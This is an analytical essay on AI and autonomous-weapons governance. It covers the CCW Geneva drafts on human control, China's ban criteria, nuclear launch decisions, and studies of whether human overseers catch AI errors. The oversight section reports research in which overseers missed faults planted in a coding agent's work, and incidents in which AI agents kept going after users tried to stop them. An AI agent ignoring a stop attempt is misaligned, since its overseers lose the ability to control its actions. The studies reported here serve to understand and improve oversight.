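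The US–China channel has only two members, but they have most of the world's AI computing capacity. Washington announced the channel and a regular dialogue on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement called these talks an "AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. The channel could be valuable if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company and Beijing had to decide within hours whether it was under attack. But it works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon.

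Four days after the channel was announced, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as mainly self-regulation. NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord does include an outside auditor, who might find a breach that a company would rather hide. American consumer law also forbids deceptive business practices, so a company that advertised its compliance with the accord while secretly breaking it might face legal action. The accord covers only American companies, and Chinese developers have made no matching promise under it.

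### China's position

China has long said that it favours a ban on some autonomous weapons, which sounds closer to the treaty's supporters than the American position does. What the ban would cover is another matter. In a working paper for the Group of Governmental Experts in 2022, China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones and gave five characteristics of the unacceptable kind:

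- it is lethal;
- no human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills and injures regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- it learns from its surroundings and develops in ways that exceed human expectations.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to fall under China's ban, the ban leaves out almost every weapon that worries the ICRC. For example, an army might release a drone over a town with instructions to kill anyone carrying a rifle. The drone is lethal, and it chooses and attacks its victims without human intervention. But its operator can recall it, it attacks only people who match a description, and its software doesn't change during the flight. It therefore lacks three of the five characteristics, and China's ban would not apply. The ICRC would prohibit the same drone because it targets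 people.

Few armies would want the weapon that China would ban, because a commander gains little from a machine that he cannot stop, that fires indiscriminately and that may change its behaviour during a battle. The law of armed conflict already forbids indiscriminate attacks. China's paper does say that acceptable weapons must remain under human control and that people must be able to suspend them at any time, which would be a useful restriction if it became binding. The rifle-hunting drone might fail the first condition. It would then be neither unacceptable nor acceptable under China's definitions, and negotiators would have to decide which rule applied to it.

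China abstained when the General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons in 2023 and has said it could support a binding instrument when conditions are ripe. With criteria this narrow, it could join a treaty and give up very little.

China wants the UN at the centre of international cooperation on civilian AI, while the United States does not. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China called for developing countries to have an equal say. In 2024 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on helping those countries build AI capacity, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. It was also among more than 20 countries that had nominated centres for the UN's network by July 2026, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

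These proposals mostly concern access to AI and coordination between governments, and none would cap the power of Chinese models. They also suit China's interests, because it has more to gain than the United States from a forum where developing countries hold most of the votes. Gill and Renata Dwan note in an article cited by Berliner Zeitung that neither country backed earlier central safety initiatives. Still, China has fewer objections in principle to UN standards than the United States does, and proposing comparable tests and incident reports would be a reasonable way to find out how far its support goes.

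### From guidelines to law after Chernobyl

People who want to begin with soft rules often say that such rules later become binding law. The best-known precedent for AI incident reporting comes from nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, governments worked on how to warn one another about radioactive releases but did not conclude a treaty. In January 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published non-binding guidelines on which events a government should report to its neighbours, what information it should send and how to plan for an emergency.

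Fifteen months later, on 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet Union belonged to the IAEA but did not warn its neighbours. On the morning of 28 April, a radiation alarm went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than a thousand kilometres away, and Swedish officials asked where the contamination came from. Moscow acknowledged the accident that evening.

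Experts then met in Vienna in July and August and, drawing on the guidelines, drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in about four weeks. States adopted it in September, and it entered into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion. A party must now notify "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, the states that an accident may affect, and tell them what happened, when and where.

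The guidelines plainly helped, since negotiators did not have to work out from scratch what a warning should contain. But they did not make the Soviet Union give one, and governments accepted a duty to warn only after a disaster. The case therefore supports the modest claim that soft rules can shorten a negotiation once governments want a treaty, but it offers little reason to think that soft rules make governments want one.

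Even the binding duty applies only to releases that could matter for another state's radiological safety, and the country that has the accident is the first to judge whether a release qualifies. Accidents with nuclear weapons fall under a separate article that makes notification voluntary. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no government reported an accident. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson et al., 2019) traced the release to the southern Urals, where Russia has a plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that the plant was responsible. The amounts that reached Europe were too small to harm anyone, so Russia might have had no duty to report the release even if it was the source.

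A treaty requiring governments to warn each other about break-ins by AI agents, such as the one into the Australian website, could copy much of this. But radiation sets off alarms abroad, while an AI agent may leave no sign of where it came from. Governments also know less about private laboratories than the Soviet Union knew about its own reactor, so the treaty would work only if each government also required its companies to report incidents to it. The reporting formats that the Paris signatories want to develop would help companies report to governments and governments warn each other, and work on them can begin now.

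### Whether soft rules postpone binding ones

Campaigners for a treaty argue the opposite, that a government under pressure to accept a binding rule can sign a declaration, announce that it has acted and wait for public attention to move elsewhere. At the Geneva talks in December 2021, the United States opposed a treaty and proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead. The CCW's parties endorsed guiding principles on autonomous weapons in 2019 but still have no treaty, and in November 2026 they extended the talks until 2028, according to an Associated Press report that Berliner Zeitung cites.

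This record shows that soft rules can exist for years without becoming binding, but not that they caused the delay. Under the consensus rule, the United States or Russia could have blocked a treaty whether or not the guiding principles existed. To show that soft rules postpone treaties, campaigners would need a case in which governments were ready to accept a binding rule and settled for less because a declaration was available. The rules on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents come closer to such a case. Governments accepted guidelines after an accident in 1979, and accepted a binding duty only after Chernobyl. Yet if guidelines had not been an option, governments might have refused a treaty in 1985 and ended up with neither.

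The REAIM summits fit less well with the expectation that soft rules will harden. If governments gradually accepted more after getting used to a political commitment, the number of signatures should have held steady or risen. Instead, it fell by roughly 40 per cent between 2023 and 2026, and both of the leading AI powers dropped out. The decline may have more to do with the Trump administration and rivalry with China than with declarations in general, but supporters cannot assume that commitments will strengthen over time.

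Voluntary promises have not ended the demand for stronger ones either. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that recommends a conditional treaty, notes that the reliance of many initiatives on voluntary commitments or broad principles has prompted proposals for agreements with more concrete measures. The Council of Europe also produced a binding but weak convention while the voluntary summits were still going on.

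Whether a non-binding text delays binding rules probably depends on how it is written. The Delhi declaration contains no deadline or specific duty, so a government can ignore it indefinitely without embarrassment. Guterres's deadline gives governments and campaigners a date on which to complain. A common format for incident reports would do more, because people would soon see which signatories had filed none, and a legislature could make the same form compulsory without designing its own. Switzerland favours combining binding and non-binding rules in a single instrument on weapons, which would spare states from choosing between them at the start.

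## What a requirement of human control would oblige states to do

At the preparatory meeting in Geneva in September 2026, Austria, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, said that humans "must always remain in control" of them, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia, which opposes a treaty, also endorsed human control at the meeting. Nearly every government in the talks now does so in some form. But if each state may choose the form, as Russia wants, a state could choose one that did not require it to change anything. A government that endorses human control is committed to something only when a text specifies which person must do what, at what point, and with how much knowledge of the target.

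### Three formulas for control

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the term "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It argued that a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in an attack without controlling it. For control to be meaningful, a person must understand how the weapon behaves, know enough about the target and its surroundings, and have time to act on that knowledge. Campaigners still prefer this term because it implies a minimum that circumstances cannot lower. But nobody has agreed where that minimum lies, so an army could claim that ten seconds is long enough for a meaningful decision, and its critics would have no shared standard to disprove it.

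American policy refers to human judgment rather than human control. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces field them, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement when the military need is urgent. American diplomats said in Geneva in 2018 that no single level of judgment suits every weapon, and that judgment over the use of force is not the same as manual control of the weapon.

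A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles illustrates the difference. A captain who switches it on in dangerous waters has used judgment about using force, even though nobody on board could assess each missile in the few seconds before impact. The same reasoning could cover a drone that spends days hunting for targets, if the Pentagon thought the decision to launch it involved an appropriate level of judgment for that mission.

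Robert in den Bosch, the Group's chair, built his drafts around a compromise, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines the Americans' term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control", and lets the situation determine how much of each an army needs. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) includes a background paper on the phrase, *CCW/GGE.1/2025/CRP.1*. Acheson (2026) explains in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that in December 2025 In den Bosch moved the phrase from the part of the draft that restates existing law to the part with rules specific to autonomous weapons. Supporters of a treaty could take the move to mean that control was an additional duty, so governments that accept only existing law had a reason to resist it.

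In March 2026 the United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. An officer could satisfy the American wording by thinking honestly and carefully before launch, even with no means of affecting the weapon afterwards. Many delegations rejected this wording as too weak to protect civilians. Some governments also objected that existing humanitarian law never mentions human control. Pakistan replied that the safeguards should be judged by whether they suited the challenges of this century, not by whether the words had appeared in a treaty before.

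The choice between "judgment" and "control" may already affect a commercial contract. A few weeks before the March session, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude model in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight, and the American government designated the company a "supply chain risk". Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department. The reported wording, quoted by Varella, bars using OpenAI's system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment, so read literally, it would not trigger the ban. The department's lawyers might read the clause more broadly, but the reported wording does not require them to.

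By December, the draft no longer contained the word "meaningful". For the Group's final meeting, UNODA (2026) listed a side event whose title referred to the retreat from "meaningful".

### What the 2025 and 2026 texts cover and prohibit

In den Bosch revised his draft several times in 2026, and the Group officially adopted a final report on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) puts the end of the meeting in the early hours of 5 September. In den Bosch had proposed stopping the clock, a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting finish late without missing its deadline.

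The 18 December 2025 draft of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon remains covered even if a person sets the target parameters beforehand. Acheson reports that some observers worried the word "identify" might narrow the description. If a weapon must perform all three tasks to be covered, a manufacturer could leave identification to a person, automate the rest, and argue that the text did not apply.

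The September report keeps the test of capability, which In den Bosch emphasised. Unlike the December draft, it also has a sentence on a "specific group of targets", which he took to mean a group that the attackers chose themselves. The sentence seems to exclude from the definition a weapon that officers send after one particular formation, even if the weapon finds and attacks the vehicles by itself. This may be partly why a campaign group, which Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* cites, considered the definition watered down.

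The December draft prohibits using an autonomous weapon if it is inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use, if the attacker cannot anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires, or if the target is civilian. Under a further paragraph, states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. They could keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures, an exception that In den Bosch took from the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. Some observers called this a loophole because that treaty also requires states to report on what they keep, and the draft does not.

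In den Bosch deleted the whole paragraph on 3 September. He said that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that replacing it with "should" would have suggested that states were free to ignore duties they already had. He added that the subject might return in future negotiations (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, machine transcript of the 3 September session).

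Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Armenia regretted that the text did not address transfers of these weapons or the risk that they would reach someone other than the intended buyer. Without the paragraph, the text regulates officers who launch unlawful weapons but does much less to restrict those who make, store or export them. The last-minute changes also removed references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch. Those omissions matter because many decisions that determine how far anyone can control a weapon, such as whether it has a radio link, come years before a battle.

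The ban on using weapons whose effects attackers cannot anticipate or limit probably became weaker too, judging by Brazil's complaint about the final report.

### Who must exercise control, and how

Under the December draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. The draft then lists measures that states "should" take. This wording is cautious because "is needed" describes a condition for obeying the law, and "should" recommends ways of meeting it. A government that wanted to turn the paragraph into a treaty duty would have to change the verbs.

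In September the phrase became "control and human judgment", the wording that both In den Bosch and Türkiye use. Days earlier, Human Rights Watch had asked the Group, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), to attach "human" to both nouns. In the new order it clearly belongs only to "judgment". A government could therefore argue that software may supply the control. For example, a program that shuts a drone down when it crosses a boundary controls the drone without anyone watching. Human Rights Watch still describes the result as affirming "human control and judgment". That reading is reasonable, since the paragraph concerns the role of people, but it is no longer the only one possible. Reuters reports that Washington had sought flexibility on this subject.

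The Group also narrowed the range of law that human control must help uphold. The December draft refers to international law, "in particular" humanitarian law. In den Bosch described the adopted version as covering international law "applicable in armed conflict", while Human Rights Watch reads it as covering only humanitarian law. The difference could matter because human rights law still applies to some extent in war.

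The measures for exercising control changed less than the phrase. In the December draft, a responsible chain of command operates the weapon and a human assesses the legal obligations, with "due regard for ethical considerations". The final report omits the reference to ethics, which was the only passage that might have required an officer to consider whether a lawful attack was still wrong. That concern underlies the ICRC's dignity argument.

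The draft also says that a weapon's software must not "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the flight. Observers objected that "significantly" was vague. In den Bosch chose "material" in September because he thought it technically clearer than "substantially", another candidate. A drone sent to find radar trucks would be making a material change if it began attacking every truck. It's less obvious whether extending its search by 500 metres would be material, and the new wording doesn't settle that.

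Under the December draft, states should make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "or", a drone that nobody can contact after launch meets this recommendation if it blows itself up when its fuel runs low. The ICRC would allow that only when supervision and recall are not feasible.

In December the draft also called on states to ensure that the relevant people understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations. In den Bosch changed this in September because he thought understanding was difficult to guarantee. States should now ensure that the weapon's use and effects *can be* understood. A ministry could meet the new requirement by issuing an accurate manual, but under the old one it would also have had to check whether crews understood the manual.

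The words "predictability", "reliability", "traceability" and "explainability" were repeatedly added to and removed from the drafts. A traceable weapon leaves records from which investigators can reconstruct an attack, and an explainable one lets them work out why it chose its target. Observers complained in January that language on some of these qualities was missing from the December draft. All four words were in the draft of July 2026, and on 3 September In den Bosch was still trying to keep them by adding definitions. The report that the Group adopted after three years of talks left them out, and on this point offered no more than the December draft.

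That last day also shows how little influence the text's supporters had. On 3 September, Switzerland called the revised draft the minimum needed to move forward and warned that further dilution could endanger the whole package. Brazil said further dilution would be "untenable", and Belgium said the text should only get stronger. A day later, all three joined the consensus on a weaker text. Presumably, they feared ending up with no text, while the states asking for cuts could accept that outcome.

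### Limits on the mission, and accountability afterwards

The strongest practical part of the December draft deals with the scale of an operation. Under it, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself, so that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control its effects. They should also keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects". That phrase is looser than the ICRC's reading of it, which is a restriction to military objectives by nature. A government could claim that a bus is a military object while it is carrying soldiers.

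The July draft dropped the restriction on objects but kept the limits on time, space, targets and numbers. Human Rights Watch does not list these limits among the last-minute losses, so they presumably survived in some form. Neither the December nor the July draft sets a figure. A figure would be hard to choose, since an hour over a crowded town is far more dangerous than a day over open sea, but without one an army can set very generous limits and still claim to comply.

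Under the December draft, people and states remain responsible for their decisions and cannot transfer that responsibility to machines. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed this wording in March. The draft also requires effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may have broken humanitarian law, and recommends interfaces that operators can understand, written guidance, and training.

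In den Bosch revised two paragraphs in this part in September to reflect that states have different obligations. He cut one of them to its essentials to avoid "dictating or interfering in internal matters", which suggests that it was the paragraph on investigations. If two allied armies used the same drone and each killed a family by mistake, both governments would accept that a human being was responsible, but they might have quite different duties to find out who.

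### Türkiye's recorded understanding

How governments interpret the report matters because they will bring those interpretations to the next two years of talks. Türkiye gave the fullest interpretation. According to the United Nations transcript, it read its statement before the adoption and asked the Group to record it and publish it on the convention's official website, and In den Bosch agreed.

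Türkiye holds that the paragraphs on control add nothing to existing law and should not be read "as requiring constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use. It takes the word "must" in these paragraphs to describe existing duties, and only for the states that already have them. It adds that the paragraph on mission parameters allows a weapon to perform autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits that a person has approved in advance.

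Türkiye's position on constant control is well founded. The characterization covers weapons that work without an operator's intervention, so requiring continuous direct control would in effect ban all of them. Neither the December draft nor the ICRC's proposals go that far. A person can control such a weapon by steering it or by choosing its target type, area and time limit in advance.

The claim that the text adds nothing to existing law is more debatable. Humanitarian law requires attackers to take precautions, but no article requires them to stop a weapon from changing its own mission or to fit a self-destruct mechanism. Türkiye's statement makes sense only if it thinks at least some of these measures are optional, since it would otherwise lose nothing by accepting them in a treaty. No other delegation contradicted the statement, but the meeting was hurried and near its end, so their silence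 is weak evidence that they agreed.

### A loitering munition with six hours to search

Suppose an officer launches a loitering munition over 40 square kilometres of farmland with three villages in it. For six hours it will search for military vehicles carrying air-defence radars, which it recognises by their signals and outline. It has one warhead and destroys itself if it finds no target. It has no radio link because the enemy would jam one. All the texts would treat it as an autonomous weapon because it chooses which radar vehicle to attack.

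| Feature of the mission | ICRC's position | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report | Türkiye's reading of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar vehicles as targets | Acceptable, as military objectives by nature | Acceptable, as "military objects" | Acceptable if each is a lawful target | Acceptable if each is a lawful target |
| Six hours over 40 km² | Probably too much | Depends on whether the officer can anticipate the effects | Depends mainly on existing law | Depends only on existing law |
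| Villages in the area | Not acceptable | Acceptable if the officer minimises harm | Acceptable within existing law | Acceptable within existing law |
| No means of recall | Acceptable only if a link is not feasible | Acceptable, because it destroys itself | Probably acceptable | Acceptable |

The two additions that the ICRC proposed in August would not stop this mission, because the munition targets military radars, not people. The ICRC's legal paper would rule out the mission because of the villages, since it would confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians or civilian objects. If the mission took place over an empty desert, the remaining questions would be how long the munition flew and whether somebody could have supervised it.

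The December draft requires the officer to be able to anticipate the effects for the full six hours. A lorry travelling at 40 kilometres an hour crosses the longer side of the rectangle in 12 minutes, so it could cross the area thirty times in that period. A radar crew that fears attack may well park beside a village clinic in the fifth hour. The officer can foresee that crews sometimes hide radars near buildings, but not which building or who will be inside. She might still claim to have limited the effects if the warhead damages only the vehicle it hits, but not if it would bring down the clinic wall, in which case the draft would prohibit the attack.

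The September report raises a similar question under existing law, but gives the officer's critics weaker grounds for objecting. If the manufacturer had never measured how often the munition mistakes a civilian weather radar for a military one, critics could easily have objected under the July draft's reliability standard. Under the adopted text, they would have to show that launching such a weapon broke the duty to take precautions.

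The officer might also try to avoid the report altogether. If she photographed three particular radar vehicles and sent the munition after them, she could claim they were a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch's emphasis on capability suggests this claim would fail, because the same munition could still be used against the whole class. But the two halves of his explanation support different answers, and an army that wanted an exemption would rely on the half that suited it.

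Türkiye's reading accepts that humanitarian law applies, so the officer would still have to consider the clinic, and approving the mission in advance would not make an excessive attack lawful. But the reading would remove any separate test of control. If the officer had made a reasonable legal assessment before launch, her inability to correct it later would not be grounds for objection.

Most of these differences disappear for a smaller mission. If the officer had watched an empty square kilometre on video and given the munition twenty minutes to search it, all four standards would probably permit the attack. The wording matters most for long searches over inhabited land, where armies stand to gain the most from not having to supervise each weapon.

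### Decisions to use nuclear weapons

Governments have found it easier to agree about nuclear weapons. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022. In December 2024 Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle that human action is required to carry out a president's orders on nuclear weapons.

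The American delegation that rejected "human control" in Geneva sixteen months later served a different president, but it was also discussing a very different subject. A handful of identifiable people in nine countries decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so a rule can distinguish a president who orders an attack from a computer that orders one without an adjective such as "meaningful". Armies may launch thousands of loitering munitions in a month and gain speed by removing operators, whereas no government needs to save staff on nuclear launch orders.

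One military argument for automation is that a government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders may want retaliation to follow even if they are dead. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose in the 1980s, but reportedly left the last step to officers in a protected bunker. If so, the Soviet government chose to delegate the decision to people rather than automate it, even when planning for its own destruction.

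The Lima statement is clear because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the systems that detect an attack, assess it and present a leader with options. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. He had no authority to order a launch, so a rule that protected only the leader's decision would have allowed software to replace him. The leader would then have had a few minutes to decide on the basis of a false report.

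In late 2025, a General Assembly resolution promoted by Mexico called for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communication systems that include AI, and for assurances that such systems would not initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons on their own. More than 110 states voted for it, fewer than ten voted against, and over 40 abstained. The states that voted against included the United States and Russia, which own most of the world's nuclear weapons.

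A government can want a human to give the launch order and still object to a resolution this broad. Warning systems already process far more data than any person could check, and better software might catch the next false alarm. Nuclear powers are also reluctant to discuss how their command systems work, because an enemy could exploit the information. These are serious objections to international scrutiny of warning systems, but they don't apply to a promise that a human will give the launch order.

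That promise would be easy to turn into a treaty clause, since one sentence could forbid any state from letting a machine order the use of a nuclear weapon. The Lima statement creates no legal duty, and a later president could abandon it without notice. But even a binding clause would not rule out a case like Petrov's with no one in his role, because a president who accepted a computer's assessment after five minutes, with no independent way to check it, would have complied fully.

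## Whether human oversight works and could be made permanent

A rule that puts a person in charge of a machine's decisions depends on that person noticing when the machine is wrong. Psychologists have tested whether people do so since the 1990s, and it has also been tested in several wars, with more serious consequences. The results also bear on whether oversight could be made permanent, because governments are unlikely to keep a safeguard for ever if it doesn't work.

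### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the advice to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and made it right or wrong at random.

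Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimate the chance of changing an answer after AI advice at 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. They conclude that a little knowledge makes people trust machines too much. But changing an answer was often right, since about half the advice was correct. Participants also had good reason to take advice, because they averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing.

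In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Their paper, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compares the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 3.9 per cent of the time, and the civilians 9.0 per cent. Those figures include rounds in which the AI was right. The researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent.

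The researchers tentatively credit military education. But the cadets also did much better in practice, answering 77 per cent correctly against the civilians' 52 per cent, and they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. A 12-minute exercise done for bonus marks is weak evidence of how an officer would act after 30 hours awake. The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure apparently includes trials in which people already agreed with the AI and had no answer to change.

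People who supervise AI agents seem to miss many faults. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people use a coding agent and planted faults that the automatic checks would not catch. The participants fixed 28 of the 71 faults. In 79 per cent of the cases where they did not fix the fault, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the faults and beginners 17 per cent, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

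Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, though apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. The numbers are small, but the results suggest that people supervising a machine that usually works will soon stop checking it closely.

An overseer may also have no chance to act. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) found that users had a late opportunity to intervene, or none, in 54 of the 60 incidents examined on this point. In 17 of 42 incidents, the agent carried on after the user had tried to stop it. The sample includes only failures, so it shows how oversight fails but not how often. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that checking finished work does not reliably catch agents' errors, so people must supervise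 agents while they run. But according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software workers who approve one request after another may be acting out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, so a long list of approvals is poor evidence of control.

Experienced users do some of their supervising before an AI agent starts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers and found that they set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. Officers do something similar when they set an autonomous weapon's area, targets and duration before launch. The interviews do not show how many errors the developers' approach prevents.

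### When a person improves on the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences using Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individual results vary. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

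The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (−0.54). In one of the reviewed studies, people identified birds in photographs with 81 per cent accuracy, an AI with 73 per cent, and the two together with 90 per cent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 per cent accurate, an AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are bad at a task are also bad at knowing when to overrule the AI.

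A human made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of these systems, as most governments want for weapons. Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer made no significant difference. Removing "explainability" from the Geneva text may therefore matter less to an officer during an attack than to investigators afterwards.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of an overseer whose main job is to stop rare disasters. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 20 are unlawful, and an officer can cancel strikes but not add any. She cancels 10 of the unlawful strikes and, by mistake, 49 of the 980 lawful ones (5 per cent). She is right about 94 per cent of the targets, compared with 98 per cent for the software alone, but she halves the number of unlawful attacks. The army also forgoes 49 lawful strikes, and forgoing some of them may put its own soldiers in danger.

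### Patriot missiles, Minab and Gaza

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The system had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars. British investigators found that the plane's identification signal had probably failed and that the system's criteria for such missiles were too broad. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down an American Navy jet, killing the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the two accidents to both human and machine failures, and to an organisation used to relying on automatic settings.

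People can also cause a disaster by ignoring a machine. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian. The US Navy's investigation supports the narrower claim that the system's data showed the plane climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

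The most detailed recent case is the American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so press accounts rely on what officials told Bloomberg. The school stood on former military land, and the main American targeting database still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2018 showed a football field and brightly painted buildings. An analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a separate system.

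The planners used the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps staff prepare targets. With it, they did in minutes much of the work that used to take hours, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon had cut the teams that work to reduce civilian harm, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

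The New Indian Express article *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that none of this shows that AI chose the school. The head of US Central Command said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack. If so, the strike would have satisfied a rule that required only human approval. To prevent the strike, the person approving it would have needed the analyst's note or a colleague with time to study a recent photograph.

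Accounts conflict over how Israel used Lavender, software that identified suspected fighters in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 quoted an intelligence officer who said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target. Kahn and colleagues, citing The Washington Post, think early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the targeting reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If that is right, giving reviewers more time would have changed little, because they would have applied the same standard.

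### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that oversight rules can do harm. Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He argues that people cannot do what the policies expect of them, but that the policies still make flawed software look acceptable. An agency that buys a bad program for scoring welfare claims can answer its critics by pointing to the official who signs off each score, and can blame that official when a score is wrong.

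Supporters of oversight can reply that it works under certain conditions and that the rules should require them. One condition is enough time, because no reviewer can find a fault without time to look. Green gave the example of the people who review automated bans on Gmail accounts, who have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). In the coding experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those in which they did not. Fixing a fault itself takes time, so the difference does not prove that slower reviewers find more.

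Training probably helps too, judging by the cadets and the more skilled programmers. It should include false alarms, which the Patriot crew had not practised handling enough.

Overseers also need authority to refuse. An officer who has to justify every refusal but no approvals will tend to approve. Airports check whether screeners still exercise their judgement by using software that inserts fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of bags. This keeps screeners alert and measures how many threats they miss. An army could insert false targets into the lists its officers review, provided it removed them before anyone attacked. The coding experiment suggests it would have to insert them often.

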